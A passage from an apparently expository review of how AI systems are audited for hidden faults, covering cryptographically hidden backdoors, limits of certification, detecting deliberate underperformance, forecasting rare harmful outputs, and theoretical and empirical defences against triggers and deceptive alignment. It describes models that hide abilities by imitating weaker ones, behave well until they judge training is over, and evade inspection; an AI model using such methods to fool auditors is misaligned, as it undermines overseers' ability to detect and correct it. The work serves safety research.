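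He restores the gap by giving whoever sends the real requests a secret key. The trigger is now any pair of values (x, p) for which f(p) = x, where f is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse without the key. The key holder can find a matching p for any x, and so can put the trigger in every request. An auditor who guesses pairs will practically never find one. But this works only if the auditor can't compute f, since otherwise they could pick any p and calculate x. The result therefore describes deliberate sabotage, and it relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

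Two-model arguments of this kind are standard in statistics. Srivastava's contribution is to apply them to triggers, with explicit constants. He doesn't claim that ordinary training produces such models. His paper is a single-author preprint, and a later proof in it, about white-box probes, still contains abandoned calculations. But the proof of the bound for random tests is short enough to check by hand.

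### Certificates for every input

A certificate would remove the uncertainty of sampling by proving that a system behaves well on every input. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, also a single-author preprint, Agarwal (2026) argues that no general method of certification can be sound, complete and fast at once. A sound verifier certifies only aligned systems, a complete one certifies every aligned system, and a fast one has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. A verifier can have any two of these properties. For example, one that certifies every system, aligned or not, is complete and fast.

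Agarwal argues that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and illustrates the problem with systems that accept a number x between 0 and 1 and output 1 if x is above some threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 percent of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. The system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06. A verifier that tests no input in that interval must give both systems the same verdict, so it is either unsound, because it certifies the misaligned system, or incomplete, because it rejects the aligned one.

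A verifier that knows the standard would test x = 0.05. This test separates the two systems and gives the right verdict on every other system of this kind except the one with θ exactly 0.05. To prevent the verifier from using the standard to pick its tests, Agarwal's general result lets an opponent choose the standard afterwards. With n tests, the verifier then wrongly rejects all the aligned systems in some interval of θ at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide, or 1/22 for ten tests.

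Even this holds only if the verifier chooses all its tests in advance. If it instead always tests the midpoint of the interval where θ could still lie, ten tests narrow that interval to 1/1,024 of its original length, and the verifier can be unsure only about systems whose θ lies inside it. So the example shows the value of knowing what type of system one is testing more than it shows the limits of testing.

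For systems in general, Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of tests there are two systems, one aligned and one not, that give the same answers to all of them. This almost immediately implies that no finite set of tests can separate every aligned system from every misaligned one. Agarwal also assumes that the verifier learns about a system only by querying it. A verifier that could read θ from the system's weights would need no queries.

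The rest of Agarwal's argument does apply to verifiers with full access to a system. It uses Rice's theorem (1953), which concerns properties of what a program computes rather than how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether any given program ever finishes. For any program P, we could write a chatbot that runs P before its first reply and then insults the user. This chatbot misbehaves if and only if P finishes, so a procedure that could correctly classify every chatbot as misbehaving or not could also determine whether P finishes.

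Agarwal acknowledges that Rice's theorem applies only in a limited way to real models. It covers systems that can carry out any computation, which requires unlimited memory. Language models in use have a fixed context window and finite numerical precision, so a verifier could in principle try every input, although no computer could finish. The theorem also rules out only a procedure that works for all programs, so we can still easily prove, for example, that a chatbot that always replies "hello" never insults anyone.

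For real models, Agarwal relies instead on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no method can do this quickly for every network. This too is a worst-case result, so a method may still be quick on the networks that developers train.

Agarwal also tested a sound and fast verifier on a tiny network with two inputs and 32 hidden units, which should output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. The verifier calculates the range of possible outputs for a whole region of inputs at once. It certified a smaller square covering 49 percent of the area, but was inconclusive for squares covering 64 percent or more. This doesn't clearly show that the verifier is incomplete, because the network was right on only 95 percent of a grid of points, so the property may have been false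 for the full square. But the verifier certified infinitely many inputs without testing any of them, which shows how much access to the weights can change the problem.

Agarwal says that the ingredients of the argument are well established, but claims that combining them is new, as are the proof that the two obstacles are independent and the estimates of what remains achievable. The useful part for auditors is Agarwal's demand that anyone making a safety claim state which of the three properties it gives up and which inputs it covers.

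### Showing that an ability is missing

Auditors sometimes want to show that a model lacks an ability, such as recognising when it is being tested. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, a single-author preprint, Mahran (2026) argues that behavioural tests can show that a model can tell two inputs apart, but can't show that it is unable to unless the model cooperates. A model without the ability has to answer both inputs in the same way, so it will fail a test that requires different answers, but a model with the ability may fail too by answering as if it lacked it.

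In Mahran's worked example, the inputs are twenty solutions to a problem, each with a final answer from 0 to 9 and either valid or flawed reasoning. A judge who reads only final answers sends each solution to a model and accepts any reply with the same final answer. Two models always return a valid solution with the answer they received, but one reads both the reasoning and the answer, while the other reads only the answer. Both pass all twenty tests with identical replies. A model that mistakes every 8 for a 3 must fail, because it sends the same reply to a solution ending in 3 and one ending in 8.

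An auditor who took failure as a sign of concealment would therefore accuse the model that misreads digits and clear the one that is hiding something. Adding a second judge who reads the reasoning only partly solves this. It lets a cooperative model prove that it can read the reasoning too, but a model that hides this ability can keep returning valid solutions, and it then fails on exactly the same inputs as a model that never had it.

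Mahran proves that if a model perfectly imitates a weaker one, no auditor who sees only behaviour can tell them apart. If the imitation is imperfect, an auditor can detect it only by testing an input where they can tell the two models' replies apart. Even then, the difference doesn't show that the model is hiding anything.

These results show that a perfect imitation exists, but they don't show that a real model could work it out or would try to. They also concern only whether a model can tell inputs apart, which requires much less ability than doing a task. A program that copies its input passes the judge's test perfectly but can't solve anything. A model that answers partly at random can also pass by chance, although its chance of passing on both of two inputs it can't tell apart is at most one in four.

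Mahran credits Barnett and Thiergart with stating in 2024 that tests give only a lower bound on ability. They attributed the limit to auditors not trying hard enough to draw the ability out. Mahran shows that it also depends on what the auditor can perceive, so harder questions don't help against a perfect imitation. A source of information that the model doesn't control, such as a system log it can't edit, may help. If an auditor checks that all the sources are consistent, the model can use its reasoning to hide only what every other source misses.

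The theorem applies only when the auditor leaves the model unchanged. Mahran discusses 2025 experiments in which Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. When the models were instructed to underperform, the noise significantly raised their scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. According to Mahran, the noise breaks the link between the instruction and the poor answers before it destroys the models' ability to answer well.

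### Forecasting from near misses

If an auditor runs m tests and finds no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3/m. To learn more than that, the auditor needs an assumption that connects the tested inputs to the untested ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) assume that the riskiest inputs follow a regular pattern.

A language model that refuses a harmful request may still comply on one attempt in a million. A query's elicitation probability, as Jones and colleagues call it, is the probability that the query produces the harmful behaviour. An auditor can use it to tell how close a passed test came to failing. The auditor can estimate it by sampling many replies or, for one specific reply, calculate it from the probabilities that the model gives to each word.

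The riskiest query in a large sample tends to be riskier than the riskiest in a small one. Jones and colleagues convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They assume that, above some score, the logarithm of the share of queries exceeding a given score falls linearly as that score rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect this under fairly general conditions. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger samples.

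As a simplified example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 10^−6 probability of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10^−4 probability. An auditor may see no failure in those 1,000 tests. But the exponent has shrunk by a third, and if it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will produce the behaviour about 0.2 percent of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7 percent of the time.

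Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained only to be helpful, write 100,000 queries for each substance. For each of four Anthropic models, they then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

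The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the method based on the highest scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

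Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. The method also requires a named behaviour, so it isn't problem-agnostic. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in deployment, which excludes attackers who adapt to the model's replies.

The assumption about the tail matters most for hidden faults. The bank's chat assistant in the earlier example states false terms only when a customer mentions a discontinued account. If no test query contains the account's code, the ten highest scores come from ordinary queries, and a line through them can't predict what happens when the code appears. The forecast works when risk increases gradually from one query to the next, but it can miss a fault that a trigger causes suddenly.

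### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Wu and Hilton, defines a related problem, low probability estimation, in which an auditor estimates the probability that a model's output has a specified property, given inputs from a known distribution. Random sampling is uninformative when that probability is far below one over the number of samples, because the estimate is almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

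Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared several ways to improve estimates of rare events in small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated the probability that a model would rank a particular word or word fragment as the most likely to come next. The true probabilities ranged from 10^−5 to 10^−9.

*Importance sampling* searches for inputs that make the chosen output more likely, then corrects for having oversampled them. This can give the right answer on average only if the search finds inputs that produce the output. For the rarest outputs, it often found none and returned an estimate of zero.

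*Quadratic logit decomposition* works on the model's activations instead of on text. It splits each activation into two parts and recombines every first part with every second part, so 10,000 activations give 100 million combinations. The method assumes that the two parts vary independently, which may not be true in real models. Parulekar and Liu found that it tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities.

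*Multilevel splitting* estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Suppose an auditor scores activations by how close they come to producing the output. The auditor keeps the top tenth, makes slightly altered copies of them, keeps the top tenth of those, and so on. If the output appears after six stages, its probability is about 0.1^6, or one in a million, and the auditor needs thousands of examples instead of millions. Parulekar and Liu's version generates new activations from a mathematical description fitted to real ones, so the accuracy of its estimates depends on the accuracy of that description.

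The ranking of the methods depended on which errors counted as worse. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tended to overestimate. An auditor worried about catastrophes might therefore prefer it.

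A former ARC researcher doubts that low probability estimation, one of the main proposed uses of ARC's theory, will become useful. The researcher's LessWrong essay, *Low Probability Estimation*, describes a hypothetical AI that behaves catastrophically only when a message is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Suppose each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled messages. If the properties are independent, the probability that all three coincide is 8 × 10^−12. If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10^−4, 25 million times higher. The true probability depends on how people write messages, so no analysis of the model can determine it.

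ARC replies that an auditor only needs to know as much about such correlations as the model does. The essay's author spent a year at ARC trying to understand what this means and still can't explain it. The author also points out that ARC's method did worse than importance sampling in ARC's published experiments.

It also describes an AI that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of a particular 617-digit number, which nobody can yet calculate. Those factors have a negligible probability under any realistic distribution of inputs, so even a perfect estimate of the AI's chance of misbehaving would be close to zero. Yet the AI is certain to misbehave if someone finds the factors and shows them to it.

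### Audits that can stop at any time

Auditors often decide which tests to run, and when to stop, as results come in. This invalidates ordinary statistical tests, because an auditor who keeps checking the results will eventually find apparent evidence against a good system. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* offers a method that remains valid when auditors work this way.

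The auditor bets against the claim that the system scores at least, say, 80 percent on every subgroup of inputs above a minimum size. The auditor might start with a stake of 1, double it after each wrong answer and multiply it by 0.75 after each right one. If the system is right 80 percent of the time, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent, no matter how the auditor picks subgroups or decides when to stop. If the auditor has found a subgroup on which the system is right only half the time, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 15 tests on that subgroup.

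An auditor who fails to win this bet hasn't shown that the system is sound, so a separate bet tests the claim that the auditor's strategy will find a failing subgroup within a fixed budget of tests. The system passes the audit if the evidence goes against that claim. *Adaptive auditing* proves that no valid procedure can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used up the budget. It also proves that a pass shows that the system is robust only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a failing subgroup whenever one exists.

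In the experiments, each subgroup made up at least 5 percent of inputs. In one, the researchers simulated a system that did worse on the chemistry questions in a set of hard science questions. An auditor who knew where the fault was could detect it in 15 to 25 tests. Auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed the faulty system, and those who used earlier results to decide where to look next did much better.

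In another experiment, a language model extracted social information, such as patients' housing situations, from 81 clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, but only 58 percent in its worst category. The learning auditor wasn't told the categories, but it sampled more often from those where the model was less accurate.

The conclusions from 20 tests are consistent with needing three million tests to detect a one-in-a-million failure, because they apply only to subgroups above a minimum size and don't rule out rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a million, a subgroup that makes up 5 percent of inputs and contains every failure is still 99.998 percent accurate.

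For more common failures, the definition is strict, because any set of inputs can be a subgroup. Suppose a system always gets the same 1 percent of inputs wrong. Those inputs and any other 4 percent form a subgroup on which the system is right only 80 percent of the time, below the 83 percent threshold in the clinical experiment. As with other adaptive searches, the auditor can find that subgroup with a realistic number of tests only if similar inputs tend to fail together.

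## Detecting misbehaviour at the moment it occurs

A monitor only has to judge the message a user has just sent, so it doesn't have to search for a trigger among 10^47 possible messages. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can hide a behaviour so well that nobody with realistic computing power can find it by inspecting the model in advance, even with full access to the weights. An inspector who can't find the behaviour in advance may still be able to recognise the trigger when it arrives. In 2022, ARC expected recognising the trigger to be "radically easier" than finding the hidden behaviour beforehand.

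In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) worked out under what conditions misbehaviour can be detected as it occurs. They make an assumption about how the trigger is chosen, but none about what the misbehaviour is.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

In their model, a system is a function that answers each input with 0 or 1. An attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class, such as all neural networks of a certain design. One input x* is then drawn at random from the distribution to be the trigger. The attacker replaces f with a function f* from the same class. The two functions must give different answers at x*, but may differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the distribution.

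The defender receives one function and one input. Half the time these are the original function and a fresh random input, and half the time they are the altered function and the trigger. The defender has to decide which, and guessing is right half the time. They can read the function's full description and run it on random inputs, but they never see the other function. A class of functions is "defendable" with a given confidence if some method is right at least that often against every attacker.

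Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or reject loans, and an attacker alters it so that one randomly drawn applicant gets the opposite decision. The defender sees a model and an application, and has to judge whether someone changed the model's decision on that application. The defender only needs to know what the original model would have decided, not what makes a loan decision bad, so the method is problem-agnostic. However, it treats the original model as correct, so if that model was already unfair to an applicant, the defender has no reason to object.

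### Why the trigger has to be random

If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input where they differ as the trigger, and call either function the original. The defender could not tell which function had been altered.

A random trigger doesn't help if the attacker sees it before choosing the original function. Christiano and colleagues show this with functions that return 1 at exactly one input and 0 at all others. The attacker can choose an original function that returns 1 at the trigger, and an altered function that returns 1 at some other random input. The defender then sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger. If there are a million possible inputs, the original function almost certainly returns 0 at the random input, and the altered function returns 0 at the trigger.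 Both cases look like a random function with an unrelated input, so the defender can do practically no better than guess.

In the actual game, the attacker has to choose the original lock before the trigger, x*, is picked at random. The trigger almost certainly doesn't open that lock, so the only lock in the class that responds differently to x* is the one that x* opens. The defender can therefore raise the alarm whenever the code they are given opens the lock. This rule fails about one time in a million, when the trigger happens to be the original lock's own code.

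Randomly placed failures were the hardest for auditors to find by searching, because no choice of tests could beat random sampling. Random placement helps a monitor, however, because the attacker can't put the trigger where the original function already does something odd.

### How rare the differences must be

The defender's chances depend on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The locks have a VC dimension of 1, because no lock opens with two different codes. A class that contains every function on a million inputs has a VC dimension of a million.

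Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence a defender can guarantee is

max(1/2, 1 − c × d × ε),

where d is the VC dimension and c stays between fixed limits for every large d. Their proof shows that some method always achieves at least 1 − 15dε, and that no method can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, unless these values fall below one half.

Suppose the VC dimension d is 1,000. If the two functions differ on one input in a million, dε is 0.001, so, ignoring constants, the defender can be about 99.9 percent confident. If they differ on one input in a thousand, dε is 1 and the defender can only guess. The table shows the limits with the constants from the proof.

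| How often the functions may differ | Some method guarantees at least | No method can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |

The upper limit comes from a set of d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Suppose the original function's labels for these inputs are set by coin tosses, and the attacker reverses the trigger's label. The result still looks like a list of coin tosses, so the defender learns nothing from it. If the class contains every possible function and all inputs are equally likely, this applies to every input, and no defender can beat guessing, as in the averaging argument.

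The game presents the trigger half the time, which makes false alarms seem less of a problem than they would be in practice. In ordinary traffic, at most a fraction ε of answers are altered, but the guarantee allows false alarms at a rate of roughly dε, where d is the VC dimension. If d is 1,000, there could be about a thousand false alarms for each altered answer. The real rate may be much lower than the guarantee allows, and there would be fewer false alarms per altered answer if an attacker sent the trigger often.

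### Predicting what the original function would have answered

The defender learns from the function they received, since even an altered function agrees with the original on almost every input. They run it on a batch of random inputs, train a predictor on the outputs, and use the predictor to predict the output for the suspect input. If the prediction differs from the function's output, the input may be the trigger.

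A larger batch gives better predictions. With m − 1 examples, the best learning method is wrong on at most a fraction d/m of new inputs, on average. But each example also has up to an ε chance of being an altered answer, which could mislead the predictor. Christiano and colleagues set m at about 1/(5ε), so that each batch has at most about a one in five chance of containing an altered answer. The defender repeats the procedure with many separate batches and takes a majority vote, in which the clean batches outnumber the contaminated ones.

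Voting doesn't help if the predictor tends to get this input wrong even from clean examples. This case accounts for the dε in the theorem, and the proof uses the random trigger to bound it. The predictor's error rate is an average over random inputs, so an attacker who could choose the trigger would choose an input that the predictor usually gets wrong.

Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the functions differ on one input in a million. Each batch then contains 200,000 inputs, and the average prediction error is at most 0.5 percent. With about 2,000 batches, contaminated ones are very unlikely to decide the vote. Taken literally, the method therefore runs the function 400 million times to judge a single input. If the functions differ on one input in a thousand, each batch can contain only 200 inputs, which is too few for any useful guarantee about such a large class.

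Christiano and colleagues also analyse a method in which the defender draws another function at random from the class instead of training a predictor from scratch. Functions closer to the given one are exponentially more likely to be drawn. The defender then checks whether the two functions give the same answer. The original and altered functions are so similar that they have nearly the same neighbours, and most of these neighbours answer the trigger as the original did. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, so an error of 0.1 percent becomes about 0.7 percent, again leaving constants aside. But the method needs only one draw, and a defender might approximate it by making small random changes to a network's weights. The defender can also measure how well the neighbours agree with the given function, instead of relying on a bound for the worst function in the class.

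### What a fast defender can do

These guarantees do not account for computing time, and the learning method in the main proof takes exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues therefore also ask what a defender can do in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length and of the inverse of the permitted error.

If a fast algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, the defender can use it in the voting method, so the class has a fast defence too. Some classes that no fast algorithm can learn also have a fast defence. One example is a class of 2^n functions on n-bit inputs, all of whose answers are independent random bits. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a similar function to substitute, and the defender wins by never raising the alarm.

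This defence is trivial. In a less trivial version, each function may also have one exceptional input, and the defender reads the function's description to check whether the given input is the exception. The proof assumes that every program can consult a shared source of random bits. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a similar class exists without that source, but they have no natural example of a class that is hard to learn and still has a fast defence.

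For some classes, no fast defence works. One such class is Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates and are about as expressive as neural networks. Under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's answer at a single input so that no fast defender does noticeably better than guessing.

With unlimited time, a defender would almost always win the same game. Suppose the circuits take 100-bit inputs and have descriptions of at most a million bits. There are then at most about 2^1,000,000 circuits, so their VC dimension d is at most about a million. A change at one of the 2^100 inputs gives an ε of about 8 × 10^−31, so dε is about 10^−24. The circuit's description and behaviour contain enough information to identify the trigger, but no fast method can extract it.

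Small decision trees are at the other extreme. A decision tree reads one bit of the input, then another that depends on the first bit's value, and so on until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The defender counts the bits the tree reads on the given input and raises the alarm if there are too many. This takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

To see why it works, suppose all inputs are equally likely. If an input's path through the tree contains k different questions, that input shares its leaf with a fraction 2^−k of all inputs. An attacker who changes the answer at x* also changes it for every input that shares a leaf with x* in both the original and altered trees. If the change affects very few inputs, the path to x* must be long in at least one of the trees. It is probably short in the original, because x* is random and few inputs follow long paths in a tree with few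 leaves, so a long path is a sign of tampering. For trees with up to 1,000 leaves, raising the alarm when the path contains 17 or more questions gives at least 99 percent confidence, provided the trees differ on fewer than one input in 10 billion.

Christiano and colleagues call this a "mechanistic" defence, because it uses the way the function computed its answer. Such defences are harder to find for more complicated functions. Thomas Read found two logical formulas that differ on only one input, the trigger, although every gate in the altered formula receives each combination of signals at least one time in eight. A monitor that checked the gates for unusual signals would find nothing. If the defender first rewrites the altered formula in a simpler form, one part of it becomes active on only two of the 2^n inputs, including the trigger.

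A fast mechanistic defence may not be possible even with a trusted source of correct answers. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes a case where the defender has a slow, trusted model and needs to detect when a faster model's answer would differ, without waiting for the slow one. In the essay's extreme example, the slow model plays chess by searching every line of play, and the fast one is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but the author can't imagine how to match the network's activations to steps in the search. ARC is still pursuing this approach. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director describes the agenda as finding mechanistic explanations of neural networks' behaviour and using them to detect misalignment.

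### Networks with billions of parameters

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the Alignment Research Center's post about these results, says that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a network with 7 billion parameters, dε is therefore below 1 only if the original and altered versions differ on fewer than one input in 7 billion. For the proof's constants to guarantee 99 percent confidence, the versions would have to differ on fewer than about one input in 10 trillion, and each batch would contain about 2 trillion inputs. The bank's chat assistant in the earlier example states false terms in one conversation in 100,000. If it has 7 billion parameters, dε is 70,000, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

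The Alignment Research Center argues that the position may be better than this. Bounds based on VC dimension are "notoriously weak" for neural networks, which in practice learn from far fewer examples than the bounds require. The voting method relies on learning, so it would benefit too. This is plausible, but a defender who relied on this argument would need experiments to show how well the method works, because the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

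The other reason is that misbehaviour may have to be very rare to survive training. If it occurred much more often than one time in d, it would keep appearing during training, and training would remove it. This assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and that training penalises the misbehaviour when it appears. If the people or models grading the replies can't recognise a false statement, or if someone has added examples that reward the misbehaviour, it could be far more common and still survive.

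### Whether training picks triggers at random

Christiano and colleagues study this game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can act against its developers later. The original function represents a fully cooperative model, the altered function represents a deceptive one, and the trigger represents an input that shows the deceptive model that training is over.

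They regard the random trigger as the weak point of the analogy. A deceptive model's reasoning about its situation, rather than chance, determines when it misbehaves, and it might wait for something that never occurs in training, such as news from after its training data ended. The voting method's guarantee covers only triggers drawn from the same distribution as the defender's examples.

Training new predictors on the model's answers may also recreate the problem, because a similar learning process produced the deceptive model. The method works in the game because the altered function is strange and the predictors recover a more normal one. But one of the main worries about deceptive alignment is that training might favour it, for example because reasoning about consequences is a strategy that works on many tasks. A deceptive model would then be the normal result.

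Mechanistic defences might transfer better. If a model has to work out whether it is still in training, the part of the network that computes the answer "no" may be active on triggers and almost nothing else. A defender who could recognise that part wouldn't need the trigger to be random. Nobody has shown how to do this for a large network. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* also raises the possibility that a deceptive model already takes small, unnoticed subversive actions during training, which would make its later misbehaviour less of a departure from its training behaviour.

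Defenders of real models also have information that the defender in the game lacks, because developers can record the whole training process. The cryptographic attack on circuits depends on a secret key, and a defender who knew the key could easily detect the trigger. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024), a talk on the same work, therefore suggests examining the training data and watching the model during training to see when a hidden behaviour appears. The Alignment Research Center also proposes changing the game so that the defender sees a record of the attacker's computation, or the original function has to be learned from data.

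### Hidden behaviours learned from examples

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can affect a model only through the labels on its training examples. If the training procedure can learn from those labels which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed through labels. The computational barrier that protects altered circuits therefore doesn't arise. The proof doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or design the training inputs around a secret.

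Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023, and the trigger was a value of at least 512 at one secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85 to 93 percent. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sets of models were only about 50 percent accurate on new inputs. The attacked models had still memorised most of their training examples, which they classified with 82 to 87 percent accuracy.

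The defender has difficulty getting examples of the trigger. Kaneko tried generating them with Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for likely trigger words. The hidden behaviour appeared only when a prompt contained every string in a secret set. The defender could learn this rule for sets of up to eight strings, though this usually took more examples than when the correct labels were available. With ten strings, most attempts failed to learn it within the limit of 10,000 examples. The search also used the exact phrase the model produced when triggered, so the defender already knew what misbehaviour to look for.

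*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, describes a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the bad output. The method trains a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. As in the voting method, these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour without the hidden one. A large difference between the two models' activations on a new prompt is then a warning sign.

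The LessWrong post *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* describes a model that misbehaves when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter did not trigger the misbehaviour, but their average difference was still about six standard deviations above that of ordinary prompts. The researchers think this happens because the model has to do extra work to tell these prompts from real triggers. If so, a defender could get close to the trigger without sending it, which would also make it easier to search for triggers before release. The difference also rose on politically sensitive topics in Qwen2.5, a Chinese model whose censorship the researchers had not planted.

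The method needs a clean model for comparison. As a reader of the post pointed out, if both models censor the same topic, the difference disappears. In a model with no planted behaviour, the differences were smaller and formed no clear pattern, but a few harmless topics still stood out. The researchers have tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Watch the Weights* (2025) analyses the weights directly and reports detecting every use of the planted triggers in its tests, with few false alarms.

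### Correcting answers without finding the trigger

A defender may not need to recognise the trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a hidden behaviour without detecting it, using only the model's outputs. This requires an assumption about the correct answers, but the attacker may choose the model.

Suppose, for example, that the inputs are whole numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and the correct answers satisfy f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b). To find the answer for x, the defender picks a random number r, asks the model about x + r and about r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question alone is a completely random input, so if the model is wrong on 0.1 percent of inputs, the result is wrong at most 0.2 percent of the time, even if an attacker chose x because the model answers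 it wrongly.

This works without a random trigger because the defender supplies the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues have efficient methods of this kind for functions that are nearly linear or nearly polynomial. For a chatbot, the defender would need a similar rule for working out the correct reply to one message from the chatbot's replies to other, random messages. No such rule is known for ordinary conversation.

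## What an auditor's prior adds, and what a wrong one costs

An auditor who has no rule for correcting a chatbot's replies still has to choose which messages to send it before release. When the number of tests is limited, that choice reflects a prior about how likely each fault is, even though few auditors write one down.

Suppose a coding assistant either leaks passwords or deletes files without permission, but not both. Each fault appears in one in 500 tests for that fault and never in tests for the other. The auditor can run 1,000 tests and thinks the fault is 90 percent likely to be the leak and 10 percent likely to be the deletion.

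If the assistant leaks passwords, 1,000 leak tests find the fault with probability 1 − 0.998^1,000, or about 86 percent. The auditor puts the probability of a leak at 90 percent, so running only leak tests has an overall 78 percent chance of finding the fault. Running 500 tests of each kind has a 63 percent chance, whichever fault is real.

| Leak tests / deletion tests | Success if it leaks passwords | Success if it deletes files | Success under the 90/10 prior |
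|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 / 0 | 86% | 0% | 78% |
| 800 / 200 | 80% | 33% | 75% |
| 500 / 500 | 63% | 63% | 63% |

No other split does better under this prior than running only leak tests. But if the assistant actually deletes files, the auditor finds nothing.

We can also infer an auditor's prior from the tests they choose. For an auditor who wants the best overall chance of finding the fault, running only leak tests makes sense if the leak is at least 88 percent likely. The 800/200 split is best at about 77 percent, and the even split at 50 percent. This doesn't work for an auditor who cares most about the worst case, because they would choose the even split whatever they believed. An auditing tool's default test scenarios also imply a prior, which matters for the AuditBench results in the next section.

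An inaccurate prior can still be useful. Running only leak tests beats the even split whenever the true chance of a leak is above 73 percent, so an auditor who puts that chance at 90 percent when it is really 75 percent still gains a little.

### How clean tests change a prior

An auditor can use Bayes' rule to update a prior after each result. The auditor multiplies the weight of each possibility by the probability of that result if the possibility were true, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one.

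Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system fails on one request in 1,000, and a 90 percent chance that it never fails. A system with the fault passes 1,000 random tests with probability 0.999^1,000, or about 0.368, while a faultless one always passes. After 1,000 clean tests, the probability of the fault is therefore

(0.1 × 0.368) / (0.1 × 0.368 + 0.9 × 1),

or about 3.9 percent. If the suspected fault occurs in one request in a million, the same 1,000 tests only reduce its probability from 10 to 9.99 percent. Getting down to 3.9 percent would take a million tests.

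Clean tests can even raise the probability an auditor assigns to a rare fault. Suppose the auditor initially assigns 10 percent to the one-in-1,000 fault, 10 percent to the one-in-a-million fault and 80 percent to a faultless system. After 10,000 clean tests, the common fault is practically ruled out, but the probability of the rare one has risen to 11 percent. The common fault's lost probability is split between the other two possibilities roughly in proportion to their initial probabilities, because the tests hardly distinguish the rare fault from no fault at all.

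The same rule lets an auditor recover from a wrong prior. After 1,000 clean leak tests on the coding assistant, the probability of a leak has fallen from 90 to 55 percent. After about 100 more, the deletion fault is more likely than the leak. An auditor with 2,000 tests should therefore switch to an even mix of leak and deletion tests after roughly 1,100. The chance of finding the fault is then 92 percent under the original prior, and 59 percent if the assistant deletes files.

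This works only if the auditor initially gave the real fault some probability. If the auditor gave the deletion fault a prior of zero, they would never test for it. Even with a prior of 0.1 percent, they would run about 3,450 leak tests without finding a leak before trying a deletion test.

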